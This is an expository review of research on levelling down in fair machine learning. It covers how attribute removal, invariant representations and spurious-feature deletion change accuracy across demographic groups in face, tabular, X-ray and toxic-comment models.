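### Levelling down in face classifiers

Levelling down harms only the better-served group, but a fairness method can also make both groups worse off. Suppose a model is right about 90 of every 100 men and 80 of every 100 women, and the method changes these figures to 76 and 74. This narrows the gap from ten people to two, but the model is now wrong more often for both groups. Economists would call the new model Pareto inefficient, meaning that another available model is better for someone and worse for nobody.

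Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, looked for this pattern in seven existing fairness methods. The classifiers detected 13 features of CelebA faces, such as glasses, hats, grey hair and smiles, and the sensitive attribute was gender. For each method, the table shows percent accuracy for the baseline model, then for the model with the method applied. The last row shows the method they proposed.

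| Method | What it does | Better-served gender | Worse-served gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Counts rare cases more heavily | 93.66 → 93.35 | 89.52 → 89.06 |
| Domain discriminative | Learns gender and feature together, then corrects for their link | 93.66 → 93.69 | 89.52 → 89.39 |
| Domain independent | Gives each gender its own final classifier | 93.66 → 93.04 | 89.52 → 88.93 |
| Adversarial removal | Hides gender with a confusion loss | 93.66 → 93.15 | 89.52 → 88.08 |
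| GAN debiasing | Adds synthetic faces to balance the data | 94.46 → 94.03 | 90.14 → 89.85 |
| Regularisation | Penalises unequal true-positive rates | 94.46 → 94.42 | 90.14 → 87.86 |
| FairMixup | Trains on blends of the two groups | 93.85 → 90.42 | 91.44 → 86.36 |
| g-SMOTE | Adds varied synthetic faces | 94.46 → 94.59 | 90.14 → 90.35 |

Six of the seven existing methods lowered accuracy for both genders. The exception, domain discriminative training, didn't change accuracy for the better-served gender but lowered it by 0.13 points for the other. FairMixup lowered accuracy the most, by 3.4 and 5.1 points for the two genders.

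Adversarial removal, using the same kind of loss as Xu and colleagues' disentangled model, lowered performance by 0.5 points for the better-served gender and 1.4 points for the worse-served gender. The true-positive rate, the share of people with a feature whom the model correctly detects, fell much more, from 72.3% to 59.6% for the better-served gender and from 57.1% to 40.7% for the other. The gap in this rate widened from 15.2 to 18.9 points.

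The paper's summary states that the best-performing groups suffered most. For accuracy, this is true of only two of the seven methods, domain independent training and GAN debiasing. The claim fits the true-positive rates better in some cases. With FairMixup, the rates fell from 80.9% and 72.9% to 47.9% and 44.3%, which cut the gap between them by more than half.

Differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence, because Zietlow and colleagues do not report how much the scores in this comparison varied across training runs. They also identify the higher-scoring and lower-scoring gender separately for each of the 13 features before averaging. The lower-scoring group may be men for one feature and women for another, so the averages do not show which gender lost more.

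### Why equalising errors can fail in large networks

Zietlow and colleagues explain part of the result by splitting a group's expected error into noise N, bias B and variance V. Noise comes from people disagreeing about the right label. Bias is the error that remains because the model cannot fit the pattern, and variance is the extra error from having learned on one limited set of examples. The gap between groups a and b is then

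gap = |(N_a + B_a + V_a) − (N_b + B_b + V_b)|

A large image network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so the bias terms are close to zero. Most image datasets also keep only one label per picture, so the measured noise is zero. That leaves roughly |V_a − V_b|, a difference in how well the model handles new faces from each group.

When a model's errors on the training photographs are near zero for everyone, a penalty for unequal errors there has almost nothing to correct. The penalty can still narrow the gap in true-positive rates on new photographs by pushing the model towards giving everyone the same answer, but this makes the model worse. This argument concerns penalties on errors, whereas adversarial removal penalises the representation, so the evidence for that method is the measured loss rather than the theory.

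If the problem is handling new faces, more varied examples of the worse-served group should help. Zietlow and colleagues used a method they call g-SMOTE to generate synthetic faces by blending similar ones. Accuracy rose for both genders, by 0.1 and 0.2 points, but the gap in true-positive rates grew from 12.5 to 15.1.

Some trade-off remained when the researchers compared four groups, formed by gender and by whether the person had the feature. Concentrating the synthetic faces on whichever group had the lowest accuracy raised the lowest group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The researchers recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-performing group and collecting more data for that group.

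### Adversarial removal among thirteen methods

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran 13 methods ten times each under the same conditions. One task was to detect blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Another was to recognise gender in UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with either age or race as the sensitive attribute. The last was to recognise objects in CIFAR-10S, where the "attribute" is whether a picture is in colour or greyscale.

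Of the six methods applied during training, adversarial removal had the lowest accuracy on every dataset. It also had the largest gap in true-positive rates of the ten methods applied before or during training. The table compares it with three of the others.

| Method | CelebA, gender | UTKFace, age | UTKFace, race | CIFAR-10S, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
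| Bias mimicking | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Domain independent | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Yang and colleagues judged bias mimicking the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. This method draws subsets of the data so that each class has the same mix of groups. As in *EMO-Debias*, changing the data worked better than removing the attribute from the representation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the features a model uses for its task are connected to the sensitive attribute, so removing the attribute damages those features.

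The race result on UTKFace shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. After adversarial removal, overall error rates differed between the race groups by less than 0.01, one of the smallest differences in the comparison, but true-positive rates differed by 0.23. The model must have predicted one gender too often for one group and the other gender too often for the other group, which left their overall error rates nearly equal.

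Yang and colleagues report only overall accuracy and the gaps between groups, and they give no results for an untreated model. Readers can use these figures to rank the methods, but cannot tell how much accuracy any group lost.

### Can equality justify a loss?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this kind of reporting conceals a moral problem. (Chris Russell also co-wrote the paper by Zietlow and colleagues.) Most fairness methods treat a smaller gap as success, and many achieve it by making every group worse off or by worsening results for the better-served group. For example, if a medical screening model finds 70% of cancers in one group and 60% in another, lowering the first figure to 60% makes the rates equal. But it also misses ten more people in every hundred with cancer in the first group, without helping anyone in the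 second group.

The stronger reply is that one group's advantage can harm the other. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a model that reads men's expressions more accurately than women's. Well-suited men then reach the top of the list more reliably than well-suited women, and because jobs are limited, reading men less accurately could help women get hired. A system that plainly works worse for one group can also stigmatize its members by implying that errors about them matter less. They might prefer a slightly worse system that treats everyone alike. A weaker reply is that equality has value in itself, so a small loss of accuracy can be justified even when nobody gains, but few people would accept that for cancer screening.

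Whether these benefits outweigh the loss depends on the use, and judging that requires measuring both. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers in fair machine learning do not measure or report what is needed to justify levelling down in practice. The reply also applies only when groups have become more equal, so it does not cover the adversarial removal that Zietlow and colleagues tested, which lowered accuracy for both genders and widened the gap between them.

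Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates. For the true-positive rate (TPR), the rule would be

TPR(g) ≥ k for every group g

In the screening example, setting k at 70% would require the model to find more cancers in the second group, and finding fewer in the first would break the rule. A model usually finds more cancers by flagging more people, which also produces more false alarms. Zietlow and colleagues note that a model could reach a perfect true-positive rate by flagging everyone, so a minimum rate also needs a limit on false alarms.

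## What follows when groups differ in how often an outcome occurs

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, as in the earlier example of 60 excited women and 30 excited men, a model with marginal invariance has to make mistakes, however good its data. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that, in general, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Parikh and colleagues also credit this bound to McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*.

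### Why the errors must add up

For a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an utterance is high in activation, let π_m and π_w be the base rates for men and women, and let e_m and e_w be the model's error rates for each group.

1. The final classifier sees only the representation. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the classifier must predict "high" equally often for men and for women. Call this shared rate q.
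2. False positives push the number of "high" predictions above the true number, and misses push it below. The difference between the two numbers is therefore never larger than the number of errors, so e_m ≥ |q − π_m| and e_w ≥ |q − π_w|.
3. Wherever q lies, its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the distance between them.

Putting these together gives

e_m + e_w ≥ |q − π_m| + |q − π_w| ≥ |π_m − π_w|

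Only the first step of the argument uses the representation. The rest requires just equal prediction rates, so the bound applies to any method that achieves demographic parity, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network. The bound also means that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in outcome rates.

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the model's errors on the groups but does not determine how much of it comes from each group. Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound also does not depend on group size, so a model's overall error can be small while its error on a minority is large. The bound applies to the errors after removal, not to the increase, so if the baseline model's errors already exceed it, the proof alone does not show that removal will add any.

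### Who bears the cost in an idealised case

Suppose that high activation is the true label for 30% of men's utterances and 50% of women's, and that a model can predict the label perfectly from the recordings. The baseline model then makes no errors. A model with marginal invariance must label the same share q of each group's utterances "high", and the best values of q lie between 0.3 and 0.5. It therefore wrongly labels q − 0.3 of all men's utterances "high" and fails to label 0.5 − q of all women's utterances "high" when it should.

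| Shared rate q | Men's error | Women's error | Overall error if women supply 30% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |

The errors add up to 0.20 in every row, but the overall error differs because the groups differ in size. If women supply a share w of the utterances,

overall error = w(0.5 − q) + (1 − w)(q − 0.3)

Raising q by 0.01 reduces the overall error rate by 0.01w among women and increases it by 0.01(1 − w) among men. When women are the minority (w < 0.5), the increase is larger than the reduction, so overall error is lowest at q = 0.3, where all the extra errors fall on women. If men were the minority, the extra errors would all fall on men. When the groups are the same size, the total is the same however the errors are divided between them, so the training objective does not favour any particular division.

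At q = 0.3, the encoder outputs "high" for every excited man but for only three in five excited women. To hide gender in its output, it has to detect each speaker's gender and treat equally excited men and women differently.

Weighting the classes can change which group bears the loss. *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) uses a cost-sensitive error that weights a false positive by c and a miss by 1 − c. In this example, the loss falls on women if c is greater than their share of the data, w, and on men if c is smaller. Ordinary training weights the two errors equally, so c is ½. Many emotion models instead give rare and common classes equal total weight, which is equivalent to setting c to the overall share of "high" utterances, here 0.3 + 0.2w. This is greater than w only if women supply less than 37.5% of the data. With 40% women, then,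 the loss would fall on women under ordinary training and on men under class-weighted training.

The measured loss for each group also depends on the choice of score. At q = 0.3, the model has an error rate of 0.20 for women because it misses two-fifths of their "high" utterances, and their unweighted average recall (UAR) falls from 1 to 0.80. At q = 0.5, it has the same error rate for men because it wrongly labels two-sevenths of their other utterances "high", but their UAR falls only to 0.86.

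This derivation assumes an ideal model that has perfect inputs, hides gender completely and reaches the exact minimum of its objective. Real models meet none of these conditions, so the example suggests where to look for a loss, but not how large it will be.

### When some information remains

If removal is incomplete, the bound is weaker. Zhao and Gordon show that the errors must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the remaining demographic parity gap. In the example, a model that calls 35% of men's utterances and 45% of women's "high" has a parity gap of 0.10, so its errors need only add up to 0.10.

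A perfect probe would put a ceiling on that gap. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, prove that no decision based on a representation can have a parity gap larger than

2B − 1

where B is the highest balanced accuracy with which any classifier could predict the attribute. Balanced accuracy is UAR for two groups, so guessing gives 0.5. If B is 0.5, the parity gap must be zero. If B is 0.6, the gap can be as large as 0.2, and the base rates in the example force no errors at all.

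In the 2020 emotion experiment, probes still predicted gender with scores between 0.52 and 0.59 after Jaiswal and Mower Provost tried to hide it. If these scores are accurate, they allow parity gaps of 0.04 to 0.18, and a stronger probe would allow larger ones. The bound could explain the losses in that experiment only if the base rates for men and women differed by more than these gaps.

### Both groups' errors in an income model

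Zhao and Gordon tested their result on Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census. Their model predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. Men made up about two-thirds of the sample. They trained an opposing classifier to predict gender from the model's last hidden layer, and varied the weight given to defeating it. They published the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them, so readers can calculate the rate for each group.

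| Weight on hiding gender | Men's error | Women's error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.195 | 0.080 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.081 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.094 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.028 |

At a weight of 5, women's error rose by 0.014 and men's by 0.006, so the smaller group lost more accuracy, as in the idealised case. At a weight of 50, the increases were nearly equal, at 0.044 for women and 0.041 for men. Women's error was then higher than the 0.113 that would come from predicting a low income for every woman.

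The base rates differ by 0.197, but the baseline errors already added up to 0.275, so the bound did not require any increase. These losses must therefore have come partly from how the training worked. The clearest sign is the step from 5 to 50, which added many errors but barely changed the parity gap.

### Seven tasks with enlarged differences

The Dutch results described earlier come from a broader test by Parikh and colleagues on five tabular datasets, including Adult, and two chest X-ray tasks. In each, they increased the difference in base rates by deleting half the positive cases from the group that had fewer. For the X-rays, they deleted half the images of women with the condition.

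The table gives AUROC and the equalized-odds gap, each averaged over three training runs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. For the equalized-odds gap, smaller is better.

| Task and groups | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, class-conditional | Odds gap, baseline | Odds gap, marginal | Odds gap, class-conditional |
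|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, by sex | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch: occupation, by sex | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime: violent crime, by Black share of population | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit: default, by sex | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS: reoffending, by race | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
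| X-ray: edema, by sex | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart, by sex | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Marginal invariance reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.05 or less in all seven tasks. It lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data but by only 0.01 on the X-rays. The equalized-odds gap widened in four tasks and narrowed in COMPAS and both X-ray tasks.

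Hiding sex can make errors more equal even when base rates differ, as it did in the X-ray models. Among the test images, 31% of men's and 21% of women's were positive for edema, a difference of 10 points, but the baseline model's rates of positive predictions differed by 15 points. A model with the same true-positive and false-positive rates for both sexes would have shown a difference of less than 10, so the baseline exaggerated a real difference, and removing some of the information about sex corrected this.

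At about half the maximum strength, marginal invariance lowered the equalized-odds gap for edema from 0.10 to 0.02, but removing more of the attribute information overshot, and near full strength the gap was back up to 0.05. For enlarged hearts, the gap fell from 0.09 to 0.01, then rose to 0.05. The half-strength models did as well on this measure as the strongest class-conditional ones, and their AUROC was within 0.004 of the baseline's.

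Two details in the appendix weaken the tabular results. The first is the decision threshold. The figures above use the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on validation data. With the usual threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap only on Dutch, from 0.06 to 0.22. On Adult the gap narrowed from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. Parikh and colleagues write that the original result also holds on Communities and Crime at this threshold, but in their table the gap falls from 0.27 to 0.19.

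The class-conditional scores also conflict. On Adult, the summary gives an equalized-odds gap of 0.08, but a table of individual training runs lists gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. On Dutch, the table lists gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than the baseline, and an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 instead of 0.89. The runs may have used different settings, but the paper does not explain the difference. If the individual figures are right, class-conditional invariance narrowed the gap on COMPAS and on almost none of the other tabular datasets.

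### What the appendix reveals about each group

Parikh and colleagues report the sum of the two groups' error rates, but not how much accuracy each group lost. None of their 2,040 evaluations fell below the bound, though the bound can account for less than half of the total error. On the Dutch dataset with its original base rates, which differ by about 0.3, the error rates under marginal invariance added up to 0.70.

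The appendix shows the direction of the errors. On Adult, marginal invariance made the average predicted chance of a high income 12 points too high for women, up from about 1 point too high at baseline, and 11 points too low for men. On Dutch, the predictions were 22 points too high for women and 22 points too low for men, although the baseline was already 12 points too high for women. The predictions for both groups moved towards a common average, much as they do in the idealised example when q lies between the two base rates. However, these errors in average risk cannot be converted into each group's loss of accuracy.

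### Invariance can disappear when base rates change

When a model is trained on acted emotion, the men and women in the training data may express each emotion equally often. Suppose 40% of each gender are excited and the rest are calm, and the model's representation is "high" for 80% of excited speakers and 20% of calm ones, regardless of gender. Then it is "high" for 44% of men and 44% of women, so it reveals nothing about gender. Now suppose a call centre uses the model, and 60% of the women who call are excited but still only 40% of the men. The representation is now "high" for 56% of women and 44% of men, so it reveals some information about gender.

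Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change, as long as people with the same label still produce the same kinds of input, whereas marginal invariance usually does not. They also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them after deleting three-quarters of one group's positive cases. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 under marginal invariance, while the equalized-odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

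This matters for privacy because a probe that fails on laboratory recordings may succeed on recordings from elsewhere. The change does not harm accuracy in the example, since the model still recognises excited women 80% of the time. The bound would apply if the model were retrained to restore marginal invariance at the call centre.

### The case for marginal invariance

Zhao and Gordon also proved a result in favour of invariance. The difference between two groups' error rates is at most

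n_m + n_w + d + r

Here n_m and n_w are the errors of the best possible rule for each group, d is the distance between the groups' representations (zero under marginal invariance), and r is how often the two best rules disagree. If a representation allows nearly perfect prediction and the same rule is best for both groups, hiding the attribute guarantees nearly equal accuracy.

The guarantee is useful mainly when base rates are close. If the representation had the same distribution in both groups and one rule predicted the outcome without error in both, the outcome would be equally common in both. When base rates differ by 0.2, the other three terms must therefore add up to at least 0.2, so the guarantee cannot limit the difference in error rates to less than 0.2. On Adult, the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112, while both rates rose. Even where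 the guarantee is useful, it does not ensure that accuracy is high, only that it is similar across groups, so it is compatible with levelling down.

A different argument is that invariance limits what later users of the representation can do. McNamara and colleagues imagine a credit bureau that prepares data, a bank that uses them and a regulator that oversees both. If the bureau removes gender from the data, the limit of 2B − 1 applies to every decision the bank could make, including ones the bureau never foresaw. But an honest bank faces the same restriction as a dishonest one. McNamara and colleagues use the term "cost of mistrust" for the resulting loss, compared with a trusted user who sees the original data and balances accuracy and fairness directly.

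Parikh and colleagues' results on the Dutch dataset give an idea of how large this loss in performance can be. When they equalised only the distribution of the model's final score between men and women, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Equalising the whole representation lowered it to 0.71, with no better parity. Someone who needs fair decisions from one model and does not need to share its representation can avoid about half of the loss by equalising only the score.

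Finally, the difference in base rates may come from labeling errors. McNamara notes that comparing groups among people with the same label may be inappropriate when the labels are discriminatory. In the earlier example, where raters mislabel some calm women as excited, the base rates differ only in the labels. A model with marginal invariance could judge every speaker's emotion correctly and still have a measured error for women, because the bound applies to error measured against the labels.

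### What class-conditional invariance costs

Class-conditional invariance avoids the base-rate bound because a perfectly accurate model satisfies this invariance. However, it requires labels during training and assumes they are correct, so if raters exaggerate women's activation, the exaggeration remains. It is also a poor choice for privacy because the attribute stays partly detectable whenever base rates differ.

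Its other main drawback is the loss of calibration. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, 70% of the people to whom it assigns a 70% chance of an outcome have that outcome. Suppose again that a representation gives "high" to 80% of excited speakers and 20% of calm ones in each gender, and that 50% of women and 30% of men are excited. Among speakers who get "high", 80% of the women are excited but only 63% of the men. The final classifier receives the same "high" for both, so it has to assign them the same chance, which is wrong for at least one group.

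The conflict disappears if the model is perfect or the base rates are equal. Parikh and colleagues observed it on most tasks in their experiments. They measured how far each group's average predicted probability was from its true rate, then calculated the difference between the two groups. With class-conditional invariance, this difference grew from 0.02 to 0.15 on Adult and from 0.01 to 0.07 for edema, but hardly changed on Dutch, from 0.22 to 0.23. Marginal invariance produced larger differences on all three tasks: 0.23 on Adult, 0.10 for edema and 0.44 on Dutch.

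Two groups can have the same error rates within each class and still differ in overall accuracy. If a model misses 40% of excited speakers and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones among both women and men, it misclassifies 25% of women and 19% of men because a larger share of the women are excited.

A label can also hide differences between the people who share it. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe among patients in one group. To make patients with the disease look the same across groups, the encoder must give some mild cases in one group the same value as severe cases in the other. A doctor could not tell from that value how ill a patient was without knowing the patient's group.

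The same could happen with emotion. A "high" activation band may include both mild excitement and shouting, and if most of the shouting in a dataset comes from men, class-conditional invariance would blur the distinction between them differently for men and women. A score based on three bands would not reveal this difference, which would matter if someone reused the representation to measure intensity.

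### Can removal ever improve accuracy?

The arguments so far concern differences in how often an outcome occurs. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, make a broader claim. They call removal effective if it eliminates information about the attribute that the baseline model would have encoded, and harmless if the representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label in the test data. They argue that removal cannot be both when the training and test data come from the same distribution:

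1. A well-trained baseline model encodes the attribute only if the attribute helps predict the label in the training data.
2. Removal can therefore be effective only if the attribute is helpful there.
3. If the test data follow the same distribution, the attribute is helpful there too, and removing it discards useful information.

The first step is an idealisation. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier encoded race even though race was nearly unrelated to its task, and removing such unneeded information need not hurt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the step can fail when a model has too little training data or has not fully learned the task, and that removal might then help.

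Their formal proof also assumes that an invariant representation cannot depend on features linked to the attribute. The idealised example above violates this assumption, because the encoder has to identify women to give "high" to fewer of them. The conclusion still holds in that example, since a representation that kept all the information about activation would also reveal some information about gender.

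To test the claim, Jones and colleagues used five sets of medical images: two of chest X-rays, two of skin conditions and one of the back of the eye. They paired each set with its available attributes, such as sex, race, age or skin type, which gave eleven combinations. They trained every model five times and compared each group's accuracy with and without an opposing classifier. When training and test images came from the same source, removing the attribute lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations.

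They then damaged the training data for one group and tested on undamaged data, where removal should have its best chance. They did this in three ways:

- blurring half of that group's positive images, so that the disease looked different
- deleting half of its positive images, so that its base rate fell
- relabelling half of its positive images as negative

Removal improved the disadvantaged group's accuracy only when the images were blurred and the attribute was easy to predict from them. It brought little benefit when images were deleted or relabelled. With deletion, a likely reason is that training still had to make the groups look alike while their base rates differed, which distorts information about the disease. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a class-conditional version, which avoids that conflict, showed the same trends.

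In all three cases, removing an attribute that was hard for a model to predict substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint traces of an attribute are more tightly mixed with the features needed for the diagnosis, so an encoder cannot discard the traces without damaging those features. Gender is usually easy to detect in a voice, so removing it from speech should reduce accuracy less if the same pattern holds, but the experiments covered only medical images.

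## What follows when training data are limited

When training data are scarce, removing an attribute can shift errors from one group to another even if the attribute adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for linear regression in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Earlier work had explained losses by arguing that either the remaining features are too noisy to predict the outcome alone, or removal damages other useful information, as it must when the base-rate bound applies. Khani and Liang excluded both explanations by choosing a setting where the remaining features determine the outcome exactly and removal leaves them intact.

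The removed input is called a spurious feature because it correlates with the label but should not affect the prediction. An example is the word "gay" in a comment that a model checks for toxicity.

### A model has to guess what its data do not cover

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If it must learn three weights from one training example, infinitely many combinations fit that example exactly but give different predictions for other people. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights. They base this on earlier research, which found that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, tends towards such solutions. For features that do not vary in the training data, the chosen weights are a guess, and adding another input can change them.

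In their example, each person has three features, and the true outcome is

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

The spurious feature, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, is a function of the other three features. The only training example is [1, 0, 0], for which s = 1 and y = 2.

Without s, the model needs a weight of 2 on z₁. It leaves the other weights at zero, since anything else would increase the sum of squares, so it learns [2, 0, 0] with a sum of 4. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which fits the example equally well with a sum of only 2. Its prediction is then

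z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

so it behaves as if it had learned [2, 2, −2]. That is right about z₂ and wrong about z₃, by luck in both cases.

| Person | True outcome | Prediction with s | Prediction without s | Squared error with s | Squared error without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 0] | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 2 | −2 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Removing s harms the first person and helps the second. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the arithmetic is clear. Both people have the same true outcome, so base rates don't explain the different effects. In a group where z₂ and z₃ vary independently around zero, removing s reduces the average squared error if the variance of z₃ is more than a third of the variance of z₂.

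### Why balanced data give no guarantee

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives a general rule for when keeping s helps a group. Each group has an ideal weight on s, the one that would best make up for what the training data did not cover. Keeping s helps the group if the learned weight is between zero and twice the ideal weight, and hurts it if the learned weight is outside that range. In the example, the learned weight is 1. The ideal weight is also 1 for people like [0, 1, 0], but it is −1 for people like [0, 0, 1], who would be better off if the model ignored s.

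A common precaution is to balance the training data so that the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, for instance by adding comments until each identity term is equally common in toxic and non-toxic ones. Another of Khani and Liang's examples shows why this may not work. Let y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training examples [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0, 0] have outcomes of 1 and 0, but s is 1 for both, so it is unrelated to the outcome in the training data. The model still gives s a weight of ⅓ because this lowers the sum of the squared weights.

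The table compares two test sets, the first from the paper and the second added as an illustration. In each, s is again 1 for both people and the outcomes are again 1 and 0.

| Test set | Total squared error with s | Total squared error without s |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| [0, 0, 1, −2] and [0, 1, 0, 0] | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Removal helps on the first set and hurts on the second, although s and the outcome look identical in both. Balancing controls only how s relates to the label, while the effect of removal also depends on all the other features. Even when s and the label depend on entirely separate features, removal can still increase the error, unless the features in the test data are also uncorrelated and equally variable.

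Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. With the original outcome and training example but two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, the model gives each spurious feature a weight of ⅔. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1 and increases the squared error for [0, 1, 0] from 16 to 25. Similarly, hiding gender could increase a model's reliance on age.

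### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then trained models on CelebA to detect whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, earring wearers in the dataset were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. The researchers turned each photograph into a list of pixel values and added one input indicating whether the person wore earrings. They trained two small neural networks on 1,000 labelled photographs, one with this input and one without it, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The last column of the table shows results for self-training, a remedy explained below.

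| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy fell by 11 points for people wearing both lipstick and earrings and rose by 26 points for people wearing only earrings. These changes are far larger than the variation between runs.

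Studies of gender usually group people by the removed attribute alone. When the table's results are grouped this way, accuracy fell by 4.4 points for earring wearers and 0.2 points for everyone else. But unweighted average recall (UAR), which gives people with and without lipstick equal weight, rose by about 7 points for earring wearers and 1 point for the others. The experiment can therefore look harmful or helpful to earring wearers, depending on the score used.

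The researchers also tested a model that initially received both hair colour and earrings as inputs. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy for people with earrings only from 37.0% to 33.3%, as the theory of several spurious features predicts.

When a toxic-comment classifier was trained on 500 comments, replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a placeholder lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points for toxic ones and rose by 19 points for non-toxic ones. Across the 17 terms, the largest difference in the share of toxic comments detected shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 points. Part of that improvement may be levelling down, since detection fell so much for comments containing "gay".

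Limited data cannot explain all of the loss of accuracy on comments. Khani and Liang found that some remarks are toxic about one identity and not another, so the identity term helps predict toxicity. They also found biased labels, such as a toxic label on "username is gay", which a model cannot reproduce without the identity term.

The clearest evidence that the amount of training data matters comes from an artificial task. Khani and Liang placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to read the left one, using the right-hand digit's label as the spurious feature. The digits matched in 90% of pairs. With 1,000 training examples, removing the spurious feature lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on non-matching pairs. The difference between the models with and without this feature shrank as they added training examples,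 because the data left less undetermined.

### Self-training as a remedy

If labels are scarce but unlabelled examples are plentiful, Khani and Liang propose robust self-training:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature on the labelled data.
2. Use this model to label the unlabelled data.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on both sets.

They prove that in the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the three-feature example, it would learn [2, 2, −2] directly. This restores the first model's average accuracy, but also its squared error of 16 for [0, 0, 1]. In effect, the new model reconstructs s from the other features. Its predictions no longer change if someone alters s alone, but they can still reveal s, so the method does not provide privacy or an invariant representation.

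On CelebA, accuracy for people with earrings only stayed at 58.7%, better than the theory predicts, while overall accuracy recovered most of its loss. Accuracy for people with both lipstick and earrings remained almost 10 points lower than with the earrings input. On toxic comments, self-training raised overall accuracy only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Training on a model's own labels also risks benefiting groups unequally. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) found that it tends to help most where the first model was already accurate, because the labels there are more often right. They divided the gain from unlabelled data by the gain from having true labels for the same data. With 400 labelled comments, grouped by the race they mentioned and whether they were toxic, this ratio was negative for three of eight groups, meaning that accuracy fell. After the researchers balanced the data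 and doubled the number of labels, the ratio was positive for all eight.

### From a deleted input to an invariant representation

Khani and Liang deleted an input rather than training an invariant representation. An encoder that removes gender must also suppress or distort other features that reveal it, so it can lose real information as well as change the model's guesses. Their theory covers only linear models and outcomes without noise, and the groups in their image tasks are defined by accessories or digits, not demographics. The toxic-comment model was also a linear classifier, so only the two image tasks provide evidence from neural networks.

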